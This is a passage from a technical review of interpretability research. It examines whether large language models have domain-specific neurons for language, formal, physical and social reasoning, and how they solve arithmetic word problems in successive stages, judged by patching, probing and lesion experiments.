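The lesions produce double dissociations between domains, for example between language and formal reasoning. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between damage within and across domains was not statistically significant.

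Han and colleagues also had a program sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps. The groups roughly matched the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is expected by chance. They had set the number of groups at four beforehand, so the result doesn't show that four is the right number.

### Near-duplicate tasks

The averages for pairs within domains depend heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks form 190 of the 290 pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average overlap would be about 11 per cent instead of 12.9, and the average loss of accuracy 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

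Many of these pairs are also nearly the same task. For example, adding two numbers, adding three numbers and adding two numbers written as words count as three tasks. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a third case to judge. Such tasks should appear to share neurons under any method, whether or not the model has a faculty for the whole domain.

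A study of grammar gives some idea of how many units nearly identical tests can share. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for the units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, testing 67 points of English grammar in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Two tests covered agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this boy", "these boys"), one creating the error by changing the noun and the other by changing the determiner. They shared 86 per cent of their units. The average for all pairs of tests on determiners and nouns was 69 per cent, or about 53 per cent when measured as overlap.

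Three of the eight language tasks that Han and colleagues used are about determiners and nouns, and they make up 3 of the 28 pairs of language tasks. If those three pairs overlapped by 53 per cent, the other 25 would average only 4.8 per cent, given the reported average of 9.9 per cent. These near-duplicate tasks could therefore account for about half of the average overlap within language. But 4.8 per cent is still nearly five times the overlap between language and other domains, so the near-duplicates probably do not account for the whole division between language and those domains.

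The same calculation is more worrying for formal reasoning. Of its 190 pairs, 63 are of the same type (both arithmetic, both logic, or both programs and algorithms) and 127 are of different types. If the mixed pairs overlapped by only 3.1 per cent, the same as formal tasks overlap with other domains, the same-type pairs would have to average 37 per cent to produce the reported 14.2. That is high but possible for tasks this similar, and it would mean that formal reasoning has three narrow mechanisms instead of one.

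Han and colleagues write that mathematics and computer code share substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning do. If so, the overlap between mathematics and code is above 3.1 per cent. But they do not report the average overlap for these mixed pairs, which would best show whether formal reasoning is one domain.

### Agreement and the rest of grammar

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement use overlapping units, but that grammar as a whole has no common set. Tests of different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between "Katherine" and "herself", shared 15 to 23 per cent of their units with one another, but only 6 to 8 per cent with other grammar tests. Tests of quantifiers shared few units even with one another, although the researchers found much the same units for each test whichever half of its sentences they used.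 No unit in any model was among the top 1 per cent for all 67 tests.

Five of the eight language tasks in the larger study test grammatical agreement, and a sixth involves giving the singular or plural of an invented word. The study's "language neurons" may therefore be mainly neurons for agreement. A language domain with more varied tasks, such as questions, relative clauses and pronouns that could refer to any of several people, might look much less unified.

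Even the agreement units may not be purely grammatical. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which made the sentence odd but not ungrammatical. On average, 13 per cent of the agreement units also responded to these changes. The researchers conclude that agreement units mainly capture syntax, because this overlap is somewhat lower than the 15 to 23 per cent overlap between different kinds of agreement. But it is also higher than the 6 to 8 per cent overlap between agreement and other grammar, so some of these units may respond to any unexpected word.

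Evidence from other languages makes it less likely that the shared units depend on particular English words. In Gemma, agreement tests in English and Russian shared 10 per cent of their units, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. Tests in English and Chinese shared only 2.2 per cent. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more of their units for subject-verb agreement.

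### What changes between the two inputs

Like other kinds of patching, attribution patching misses neurons whose activity is the same in both versions of a problem. In three of the four logic tasks, both versions have the same premises. For example, one version asks, in symbols, which conclusion is right if U or W is true and U is false, and the other asks which conclusion is wrong. The model can infer W in the same way both times, so neurons involved only in this inference would get no score. The method instead finds neurons that respond to "right" or "wrong", or that combine that word with the inference. Similarly, one physical task changes "easier to stack" to "harder to stack" but keeps the same objects, a bottle and a brick.

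The lesions have a related problem. To test whether addition needs the neurons for agreement, Han and colleagues run a sum such as 86 + 15 but set those neurons to the activity they have during 86 + 16. The two sums have the same grammar, so the model would probably still get the answer right even if it needed those neurons to read the sum. The loss of only 0.5 points is therefore weak evidence that reasoning survives the loss of grammar.

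Within a domain, the swap has the opposite bias, because it also supplies evidence for the wrong answer. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the lesions in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, by setting the activity to its average or to zero. Each cell gives the points lost on other tasks in the same domain, then the points lost on tasks in other domains:

| Neurons ablated | Activity swapped | Set to average | Set to zero |
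|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The division remains with all three methods, but the losses are much smaller when the lesion only removes information. Zeroing the neurons for one physical task lowers the model's score on another by less than four points, so the model can evidently do most physical tasks without them.

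Han and colleagues had to zero far more neurons, the top 5 per cent, to show the effects in ordinary writing. They asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model's answer was still that the heated band would pull back more weakly, but it contained mistakes such as "entangment". Without its physical neurons, the answer was grammatical but had the heated band returning more closely to its original length. This example illustrates a double dissociation, though it covers only one question to one model.

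### Meaning without reasoning

Physical problems mention charcoal and steel, while social problems mention friends and secrets. The neurons in each group might simply respond to these topics. If so, a model could have the same groups of neurons without separate mechanisms for each kind of reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts were. They used four measures of similarity, ranging from a count of shared words to SBERT, a program that represents the meaning of whole sentences. Groups based on neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.39 for SBERT and between 0.04 and 0.36 for the other three measures. Neuron overlap therefore contains information about the domains that these measures of prompt similarity don't capture.

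They also estimated how much more two tasks overlap if they belong to the same domain, after allowing for the similarity of their prompts. The difference was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with the three simpler measures of similarity, but only 0.14 with SBERT, which came closest to recovering the domains. It was statistically significant with all four measures. However, a large language model probably represents meaning in more detail than SBERT does, so a more detailed measure might reduce the difference further.

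All four measures compare prompts without using the answers. Han and colleagues scored the neurons at the last position of the prompt, just before the model produces its answer. Some of the neurons they found may therefore make the model more likely to produce certain kinds of word, such as "proud" and "ashamed" or "floats" and "sinks", whatever reasoning led to those words.

Another control used GPT-2 small, which got both versions right in 77 per cent of language pairs but in only 3 to 9 per cent of pairs in the other domains. Those scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because GPT-2 mostly preferred the same answer to both versions. Its difference between overlap within and across domains was 0.37 standard deviations, against at least 0.68 in each of the large models, and fell to 0.17 without the language tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that the division depends on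 the ability to do the tasks, because GPT-2 can represent the meanings of social and physical words but lacks the division between kinds of reasoning.

This is some evidence against an explanation based on topics alone, but GPT-2 differs from the large models in other ways besides its reasoning. If GPT-2 mostly fails to distinguish two versions of a problem, there may be no consistent set of neurons for the method to find. A better control would give a large model the same words without the reasoning. For example, the prompt could state that the charcoal absorbs the light and then ask what the charcoal does. If the model used the same neurons for this as for working out the answer, the "physical reasoning" neurons would have more to do with the topic, or with the answer word, than with reasoning.

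### Attention heads

Han and colleagues examined only MLP neurons, not the attention heads that bring information from earlier in the text. The same heads might find the relevant person in a social problem and the relevant object in a physical one, with different MLP neurons then choosing the answer. In that case, Han and colleagues would count the two tasks as separate even though they share an important mechanism.

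Leaving out attention may affect some kinds of task more than others. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues examined attention and MLP outputs separately, they found that agreement mainly involved MLP units. Attention units were more important for grammar that links distant words, such as the "no" that makes a later "any" acceptable. A study of MLP neurons alone could therefore easily find the units involved in agreement but miss much of what other kinds of grammar have in common.

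In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for specialised attention heads. They used GPT-4o to break 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones, each labelled with one of eight functions, such as retrieving information from the text, recalling a fact or calculating. They then trained a classifier to identify the function from the heads' activity, and ranked the heads by how much they contributed to its decision. A head could rank highly because its activity differs between functions, even if the model does not use that difference.

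To test the heads, they almost silenced them and compared the model's answers with its earlier ones. These are the percentages of answers that stayed much the same:

| Model and heads silenced | Retrieving from the text | Recalling a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random heads | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval heads | 8.2 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recall heads | 75.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, random heads | 75.3 | 53.5 |
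| Qwen3 8B, retrieval heads | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, recall heads | 71.2 | 30.3 |

Qwen showed a double dissociation. In Llama, silencing the retrieval heads changed more of the recalled facts than silencing the recall heads did. This may be because each small question came with the previous questions and answers, so the model may have needed to retrieve something from the text before it could recall the right fact. Llama also showed a double dissociation on a different measure of similarity between answers.

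A model might need retrieval and recall in any domain. The work of Ma and colleagues therefore raises the possibility that attention heads specialise by operation while MLP neurons specialise by subject. To test this, researchers would need to examine both in one model on the same tasks.

### Why the circuit studies found less

Hanna and colleagues found much weaker divisions between domains, but their study differed from this one in at least four ways:

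| | Hanna and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Does the difference matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Connections | MLP neurons | Probably, since Hanna and colleagues found clearer groups with other units |
| Amount included | Enough to preserve 85% of performance | Top 0.1% | Yes, in the larger study's own tests |
| Model size | 2 to 8 billion parameters | 24 to 123 billion | Untested between GPT-2 small and 24 billion |
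| Tasks | Ten, mostly distinct | 46, many closely related | Untested |

Han and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold. With the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them. The ratio fell to 4.3 for the top 0.1 per cent, 2.1 for the top 1 per cent and 1.4 for the top 5 per cent. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of the largest size would overlap by only about 2.6 per cent. The actual overlap was 10.2 per cent across domains and 14.1 per cent within them.

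These last two numbers are close to the typical overlaps Hanna and colleagues found with connections, which were 0.15 between two formal linguistic tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the units and tasks were different. But it suggests that the two studies' findings about the models may not differ much. The few most important neurons for a task tend to belong to one domain, while the larger set that contributes to it is much less specialised. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping the activity of the top 5 per cent of neurons lowered performance by 43.0 points within domains and by 16.6 points across them.

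Size alone does not seem to make the domains clearer once a model is large. The ratio for the top 0.1 per cent was 3.5 in both the 24-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models, and was highest, at 5.9, in a 32-billion-parameter model. Testing models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on whichever of the 46 tasks they can do would fill the gap, as would repeating the analysis of the large models with only one task from each closely related set.

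### Comparing the groups with brains

Han and colleagues conclude that the models' organisation mirrors the human brain's, but they did not scan anyone. They used earlier research to assign each task to one of four brain networks, and acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested on brains. Moral judgement, for instance, counts as social reasoning because the network for thinking about other minds seems likely to handle it. The groups in the models therefore match a classification that neuroscientists would find reasonable. Scanning people while they do the same tasks would show whether the classification is right.

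In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six versions of a language model, each prompted or trained to concentrate on one domain, such as numbers or social life. They used each version's activity to predict the brain activity of people who were reading or listening to the same text. In all 18 combinations of model, method and set of brain scans that they tried, the matching version ranked better than chance at predicting the brain regions linked to its domain, and the result was statistically significant in 12.

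This is evidence that the activity of a text-trained model contains information related to several brain systems, and that a prompt can make some of that information more prominent. But the same neurons could carry all of it. Sourati and colleagues compared versions of a model as wholes, so they did not test whether one model has separate neurons for each domain.

### Models with a known division

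Nobody knows the true divisions inside an ordinary language model, which makes it hard to tell whether a method has found them. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built models in which a router in every layer sends each token to one of four experts, intended for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They first trained each expert on examples from its own domain, 3,055 across the four domains, and later trained the whole model on a large mixed collection.

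The experts kept much of their specialisation. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. But removing the world expert also substantially lowered scores on one set of social tasks. Removing the language expert usually reduced every score to about chance, probably because the router sends most tokens through it in the early layers.

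That last result is very different from the half-point that other domains lost when Han and colleagues disturbed the neurons they had identified as language neurons. They suggest that a model has to parse a problem before it can reason about it. If so, disabling the neurons that parse should ruin its reasoning. The neurons they identified more likely determine the grammatical form of the next word, which would fit the tasks they used and the fact that they scored neurons only at the end of the prompt.

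AlKhamissi and colleagues then used their models to check the neuroscience method that *The LLM Language Network* had applied to ordinary models. Its tests for language and reasoning units picked out units mainly in the language and logic experts, respectively, but its test for social units did not pick out the social expert. The researchers attribute this to the small number of stories in the social test, which had 10 pairs, compared with 240 pairs of texts in the language test. Whatever the reason, the method can miss a social module that exists, so its failure to find social units in most ordinary models is weak evidence that they have none.

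The check used models with about a billion parameters. The later conference version, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), extends the work to models with 3 billion parameters and looks at the top 10 per cent of units instead of the top 1 per cent.

No one has checked Han and colleagues' attribution method in this way. An experimenter could apply it to their 46 tasks in a model with four specialised experts and see whether the top neurons for each task lie in the matching expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues also trained a version whose experts started with general-purpose data. If the method found the same four domains just as clearly in both versions, its results might reflect the tasks more than the model's organisation.

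### Avoiding interference

One biological explanation for specialised brain regions is that active neurons use a lot of energy, so a brain can save energy by using only a few of them for each task. This explanation cannot apply to language models, because nothing in their training goal penalises having many active neurons. Han and colleagues therefore propose that models, and perhaps brains, separate different kinds of reasoning because this stops them from interfering with one another.

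Different kinds of reasoning can interfere with each other while a model is running. To predict the end of a detective novel, it may have to process a suspect's motives and the path of a bullet at the same time. If it used the same neurons for both, it could mix up the two sets of information.

Tasks can also interfere with each other during learning. Suppose that two tasks share one connection of strength $w$, with an error of $(w-1)^2$ on the first and $(w+1)^2$ on the second. Training on both equally leads to $w = 0$ and an error of 1 on each. With a separate connection for each task, both errors could fall to zero. If both tasks needed $w = 1$, they could share the connection and still have zero error. Interference should therefore lead tasks to use separate connections when they need conflicting settings, whether or not people think of the tasks as belonging to different domains.

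This explanation is plausible, but Han and colleagues did not test it. One test would be to measure, early in training, which tasks push the model's connections in opposite directions. If the explanation is right, those tasks should later use different neurons, while tasks that push in the same direction should keep sharing them.

A simpler possibility is that physical and social problems tend to appear in different texts, with different words, and the model learns separate neurons for separate topics. Researchers could test this by training small models on text that always combines the two kinds of problem and on text that never does. The combined text should produce more separation if neurons specialise mainly to avoid confusing the two problems while the model processes them, and less if they specialise by topic. Béna and Goodman's experiments with pairs of small networks give some reason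 to expect less, because those networks specialised only when their inputs varied independently.

Han and colleagues compare brains and language models to bats and birds, which evolved wings separately. But language models do not develop separately from brains, because they learn from text that people wrote. If people write about minds, objects and numbers differently because their brains treat them differently, a model could learn the division from the text. Training a model on data that people did not produce, such as records of simulated objects and agents, would better test whether intelligent systems tend to develop these divisions independently.

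## Tracing successive stages within one task

Comparing tasks, as Han and colleagues did, can show which neurons the tasks share but not the order in which a model uses those neurons. To find successive stages, researchers have to follow a single problem through the model's layers. They have done this most thoroughly for word problems, starting from a dissociation in test scores.

### Formulating and calculating

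Cheng and colleagues gave models problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems that take two to eight steps. The models answered once directly and once after reasoning step by step. The table gives the percentage points that step-by-step reasoning added to each score:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the whole problem | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
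| Calculate a given expression | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Form the expression, with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Form the expression, with letters | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Written reasoning helped far more with calculation than with formulation. A ceiling effect does not explain this difference in Llama 3 8B, because the model got only 45.7 per cent of the expressions with letters right when it answered directly.

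Direct answering handicaps calculation more than formulation, especially when there are several operations, so these scores do not show that the models are good at formulation in general and bad at calculation. A model writes an expression such as 12 × (50/60) token by token, and can use the first half when it produces the second. To give the value of the expression directly, it has to do most or all of the arithmetic before it writes anything. On SVAMP, a set of problems with only one operation, even the smallest Llama models often calculated better than they formulated. Some SVAMP problems also contain irrelevant numbers, which make formulation harder.

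The direction of the dissociation depends on the problems. The scores also come from separate tests, and a model that solves a whole problem at once might not form anything like an expression on the way.

### Reading the stream before the last layer

A model normally scores the possible next tokens only after its last layer. Logit attribution applies the same scoring step to the stream at an earlier point. If $h$ is the stream there, the score of token $t$ is

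$$\mathrm{logit}(t) = W_U[t] \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h)$$

where $W_U[t]$ is the vector the model uses to score $t$, and $\mathrm{LN}$ rescales the stream. Suppose the rescaled stream is (2, 1), the vector for "+" is (3, 0) and the vector for "−" is (0, 3). The scores are then 6 and 3, so the stream favours "+" at that point. Researchers can score the output of a single attention or MLP component in the same way.

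Cheng and colleagues applied this method to simple problems with one or two operations, reading the stream at the last position before the answer. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, attention brought the operation ("+", "plus", "add") to that position around layers 13 and 14. The two numbers followed at layers 15 and 16, and from layer 18 the MLPs raised the score of the answer.

Activation patching gave the same order. When two stories differed only in the verb, patches began to restore the answer at layer 13. When the stories differed only in their numbers, the effect of patching rose at layers 15 and 16, and the MLP at layer 18 had the largest effect of any MLP.

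Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, reached a similar result by stripping down the same model while it added three numbers. At the end of the first 15 layers, they replaced the stream at each position with its average over many sums that had the same token there. This removed anything the position had picked up about the other numbers. They then let the last position read from the others in only two layers, 15 and 16. The stripped-down model still solved 99.5 per cent of the sums that the full model solved. The model can therefore do all the adding at the last position, once the numbers have arrived there, without first adding two of them at an earlier position.

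Logit attribution can make a step appear to happen later than it does. In the same model, Mamidanna and colleagues found that the right answer was not regularly among the three highest-scoring tokens until about layer 24, although patching suggests that calculation begins at layer 18. The result may be present for several layers in a form that the model's final scoring step cannot decode.

### Moving a subtraction into an addition problem

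If the model settles on an operation before it has the numbers, an experimenter should be able to transfer the operation alone. Cheng and colleagues took the stream at the last position from a problem that amounts to 5 + 3 and copied it into a problem that amounts to 11 − 7. The result depended on the layer:

| Layer copied | What the copied stream should contain | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
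| 13–14 | Addition | 18 becomes more probable, because 11 + 7 = 18 |
| 15–16 | Addition and the numbers 5 and 3 | 18 becomes less probable again and 8 more probable |
| 18 | Addition, the numbers and the result | 8 is almost certain |

Neither problem has 18 as its answer. The model can produce 18 only by combining the operation from one problem with the numbers from the other.

In a second version, the donor problem contained letters instead of numbers:

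1. The model reads a story in which someone has x apples and eats y. The experimenter saves the stream at the last position, where the model is about to write "x".
2. The model reads another story, in which someone has 5 apples and buys 3.
3. The experimenter replaces the stream at the last position of this second story with the saved one, at a layer between 13 and 15.
4. The later layers fetch 5 and 3 from the earlier positions, which the experimenter has not touched, and 2 becomes more probable than 8.

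The first story has no numbers and the second has no subtraction, so the model must have used the transplanted "x − y" to calculate 5 − 3. The transfer also worked between unrelated stories and with donor problems that required multiplication or division. This is good evidence that the model represents the operation independently of the story.

Cheng and colleagues compared only the probabilities of 2 and 8 and did not track the donor's own answer, "x", so we cannot tell how often the model would have written 2. The transplant is also much simpler than moving the expression for Weng's pay, which contains two operations in a particular arrangement. Llama 3 8B solved only 16.5 per cent of the problems with two operations, so Cheng and colleagues tested transfers of two-operation expressions only in two Qwen models.

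### What it takes to show a stage

Each stage uses the output of the one before it, so changing that output should change what the next stage does. Cheng's transplant is convincing because the choice of operation comes before the calculation, and changing that choice changes the calculation.

The layer where a step happens is much weaker evidence of successive stages. A model might work out in layer 14 that an answer should be in dollars, and in layer 18 what the number is. These steps would look like two successive stages even if neither used the other's result.

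A successful probe is not enough either. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect something in a model's activations, such as whether a problem contains the number 16. It calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the stream, $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that the number is present, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on examples. With weights (2, −1), a constant of 0 and a stream of (3, 1), the weighted sum is 5 and the estimate is 0.99. If a probe works on new problems, the stream contains the information in an easily readable form. The model itself may never read it.

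*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a probe could easily mislead. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months as points on a circle, with December next to January, and probes can find this circle at the position where a month is mentioned. But patching experiments indicate that the model works out "six months after August" by adding 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle. The model combines the month and the six at the last position in layer 18, and probes found no reliable circle at that position until layers 22 to 25.

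### Four stages in a larger model

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) looked for stages in the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B as it solved longer problems. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars.

Qu and Gomes first recorded the stream just before the final answer in 1,200 problems that the model had solved directly. The problems came from 75 templates, each of which produces problems with the same outline but different names and numbers. At every layer, they measured how similar the stream was between problems from the same template and between problems from different templates. They also trained probes and tested them on templates left out of training. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

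| Stage | Last layer | Product in Janet's problem | Similarity | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the details of the story | 22 | Something is produced, some of it is used and the rest is sold | Different templates become less alike | Names and objects fall from 0.78 to 0.53; operations become easier to read |
| Planning the operations | 36 | (x − y − z) × u | Different templates become less alike again | None |
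| Filling in the numbers | 40 | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | Problems from the same template become less alike | Numbers rise from chance to 0.77 |
| Calculating | 80 | 18 | All problems become less alike | The answer rises from chance to 0.93 |

Qu and Gomes could not train a probe for the plan because a plan has many equivalent forms, and they had no way to know which one the model uses. Instead, they used patching on pairs of problems that differ in one operation, adding a neutral clause to the simpler problem to make the two equally long. They copied the residual stream at every position of the simpler question into the harder question and let the model write out its reasoning. The copy had its full effect up to layer 22, but only 21 per cent of that effect by layer 36. By then the model had apparently extracted most of the information it needed about the operations from the question.

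In a second experiment, Qu and Gomes gave the model the harder problem with a written solution to the simpler one, so the solution lacked a step. They also ran the model on the simpler problem with the same solution, which was complete for that problem. They copied only the stream at the end of the solution from this run into the run on the harder problem, and measured the model's tendency to go on to state its answer. The effect of the copying rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36.

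To find where the numbers enter, they used pairs with the same outline but different numbers. Copying the question's stream had 62 per cent of its full effect at layer 39 and 26 per cent at layer 40. Changing the operation and changing the numbers therefore take effect at different depths, which is close to Sternberg's criterion of separate modifiability.

Some of the four stages are better supported than others. Layer 80 is the model's last, so the answer has to be present there whether or not the 40 layers before it form a single stage. The evidence for the first stage is mainly that names become hard to read at one position, though they remain in the text, where attention can still reach them. When Qu and Gomes took readings just before the model began writing out its reasoning, the names became readable again around layer 40, presumably because the model was about to use them.

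The evidence for planning is causal, but the second patching experiment shows only that the stream carries a signal about whether the solution is finished, which is much less than a plan such as (x − y − z) × u. A model that reasons in writing can choose its operations one at a time and may never need the whole plan. A better test would transplant a plan with two or three operations into a problem with different numbers, and check whether the model gives the answer that plan would produce with the new numbers.

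The order looks fairly secure, because two groups found it in Qwen 2.5 14B using different problems. Cheng and colleagues placed the choice of operation at about layers 29 to 32 and the start of calculation at layer 36, while Qu and Gomes found that planning ended at layer 31 and the numbers arrived by layer 37. These results conflict slightly, since calculation can hardly start before the numbers arrive, but the gap is only one layer and the groups may count layers differently.

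Qu and Gomes also found some of the same boundaries in questions about family relationships in fictional biographies. In Llama 3.3 70B, relation words such as "mother" had become readable by layer 22, and the names that link the people in the question began to appear at layer 39. They take this as a first sign that other kinds of reasoning have similar stages. The result is also a reason not to label layers by task, because attention around layer 40 may bring specific items to the last position in any problem, whether they are numbers or names.

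### How an irrelevant clause causes errors

Suppose Janet's problem also mentions that two of the eggs have brown shells. A model might subtract those two as well and give her earnings as (16 − 3 − 4 − 2) × 2 = 14 dollars. Qu and Gomes cite a study by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which irrelevant clauses like this one reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

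Qu and Gomes wrote their own irrelevant clauses and compared them with more neutral ones. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models reasoned in writing:

| Clause added | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, without a number | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Neutral, with a number | −5.2 | −7.6 | −2.1 |
| Tempting but irrelevant, with the same number | −17.1 | −30.3 | −15.6 |

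An extra number does some harm by itself, but most of the loss depends on what the clause suggests doing with it. To locate the error, Qu and Gomes used pairs in which Llama solved the problem with the neutral clause and failed with the tempting one. They copied the question's stream from the neutral version into the tempting one. This fully restored the probability of the right answer up to layer 22, but by layer 36 it had only a tenth of that effect. The error therefore enters in the same layers as the choice of operations, before most of the information about the numbers has left the question.

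They then looked for the attention heads involved. In each wrong solution, they found the first sentence that used a number from the irrelevant clause. For each head in layers 23 to 36, they estimated how much its attention to the clause directly pushed the model towards or away from starting that sentence. This is logit attribution applied to single heads. Finally, they removed or doubled the output of the heads they had selected:

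| Heads changed in Llama 3.3 70B | Correct after removal, on problems it normally solves | Correct after doubling, on problems it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 134 that push against the wrong sentence | 47% | 51% |
| 163 that push towards it | 6% | 33% |
| Both groups | 2% | 45% |
| 135 random heads from other layers | 98% | 19% |

The heads clearly matter for solving word problems, but their supposed roles are less clear, because doubling the heads that push towards the error also corrected many answers. Qu and Gomes explain that their estimate covers only a head's direct effect on one token, while doubling changes everything the head does throughout the solution. Doubling random heads corrected 19 per cent of the answers, so some of these errors may disappear after almost any disturbance. In Qwen, doubling the selected heads corrected 26 and 24 per cent of the answers, only slightly more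 than the 21 per cent for random heads.

Qu and Gomes also checked what kinds of mistakes the model makes when heads are removed. Two people read 60 faulty solutions for each set of removed heads, without knowing which heads were missing. When both groups of selected heads were removed, 91 per cent of the mistakes were wrong or missing operations. When 297 random heads were removed, only 10 per cent were, and most of the others were misreadings or arithmetic slips. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city 42 miles wide. Without the random heads, the model chose the right operations but gave 5,570 minutes instead of 5,572. Without the selected heads, it correctly divided 398 by 3 but never multiplied by 42, and answered 398.

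We would expect this pattern if planning and calculation are separate stages and the lesion affects only planning. But it is only half of a double dissociation, because removing the random heads is not a lesion of the calculating stage. Those heads came from outside layers 23 to 36, and removing them caused very few errors. A stronger test would compare removing the selected heads with removing others in the same layers, and with a lesion that causes as many errors by disrupting the arithmetic.

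The drop in accuracy alone does not establish Mirzadeh's conclusion. If the four-stage account is right, a model can follow an orderly procedure and still choose the wrong operations. But choosing operations because certain words suggest them could itself be a kind of pattern matching, even if the failure occurs in the planning layers.

### Word problems in a cluster of their own

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, report results that seem to conflict with these stages. A year before their study of circuits, they recorded activity at the last token in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were ordinary text in five languages, questions with numerical answers, and equations written in digits or words. A linear classifier separated the language from the arithmetic with perfect accuracy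 at every layer after the initial vectors.

Kisako and colleagues then tried problems that need both language and arithmetic. Some came from GSM8K, and others put a phrase into an equation, such as the number of fingers in a peace sign minus one. They reasoned that if a model first reads a problem and then calculates, its activity should pass from the language region to the arithmetic region. The classifier instead assigned these problems to language at every layer. The problems also formed a cluster separate from both ordinary language and equations, according to a measure that compares distances within and between groups. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models have a separate arithmetic region for each format instead of a general one.

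They acknowledge that this analysis is not causal. It describes where the activity lies without testing how the model uses it, and they say that interventions that damage only language or only reasoning would be stronger evidence. This matters because two problems can be far apart in the stream as a whole and still share the part that later layers use. Suppose the first entry of the stream is 10 for stories and −10 for equations, and the second entry holds the sum. A story and an equation that both amount to 5 + 3 would give (10, 8) and (−10, 8). A classifier could separate them perfectly by the first entry, while the next layer used the same 8 from both.

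The perfect scores are also weaker evidence for separate regions than they seem, because classifiers could separate equations in digits from the same equations in words just as well. By that standard, almost any difference in format would indicate a separate region.

The models may also have calculated few of the GSM8K answers correctly. Kisako and colleagues asked for numbers alone, and when Qu and Gomes had Gemma 2 9B, one of the same models, answer similar problems directly, it got only 12.5 per cent right. Low accuracy does not explain the results for phrases inside equations, about 55 per cent of which the model answered correctly. The findings are evidence against a simple picture in which a word problem turns into the same overall state as an equation, but they are compatible with stages that pass on a small part of the stream, as Cheng's transplant suggests.

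### Whether the calculating stage is also a faculty

The circuit study of 2026 found that circuits for calculating in digits largely work for calculating in words, and vice versa. If the stage that calculates in word problems also serves many other tasks, it may be a faculty for arithmetic as well as a stage in solving word problems. Feucht and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of reuse, but they tested Llama 3.1 8B on plain sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, not on word problems.

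To find where the model stores a quantity, they used distributed alignment search. This method learns a small set of directions in the stream such that swapping the values along them between two runs also swaps the quantity. If $R$ contains the directions, the new stream is

$$h' = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

where $h_o$ is the original stream and $h_c$ comes from the other run. With a stream of (4, 9), another of (7, 5), and $R$ picking out the second entry, the result is (4, 5). Everything outside the chosen directions stays as it was.

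For months, weekdays and hours, the two inputs were easy to swap in this way just before the MLP at layer 18. After it, swapping them worked much less well, but swapping the result worked almost perfectly. For plain sums the pattern was similar. Feucht and colleagues then moved results between tasks:

- When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the fourteenth month if one keeps counting past December.
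- When they copied the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copies from months to sums worked in over 60 per cent of cases, and the model never answered with a month.

When the model gave the wrong month, the copied result was still the right sum in 63 per cent of cases. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model correctly added 10 and 20 but failed to turn 30 into the right month. So the addition stage can succeed even when the next stage fails.

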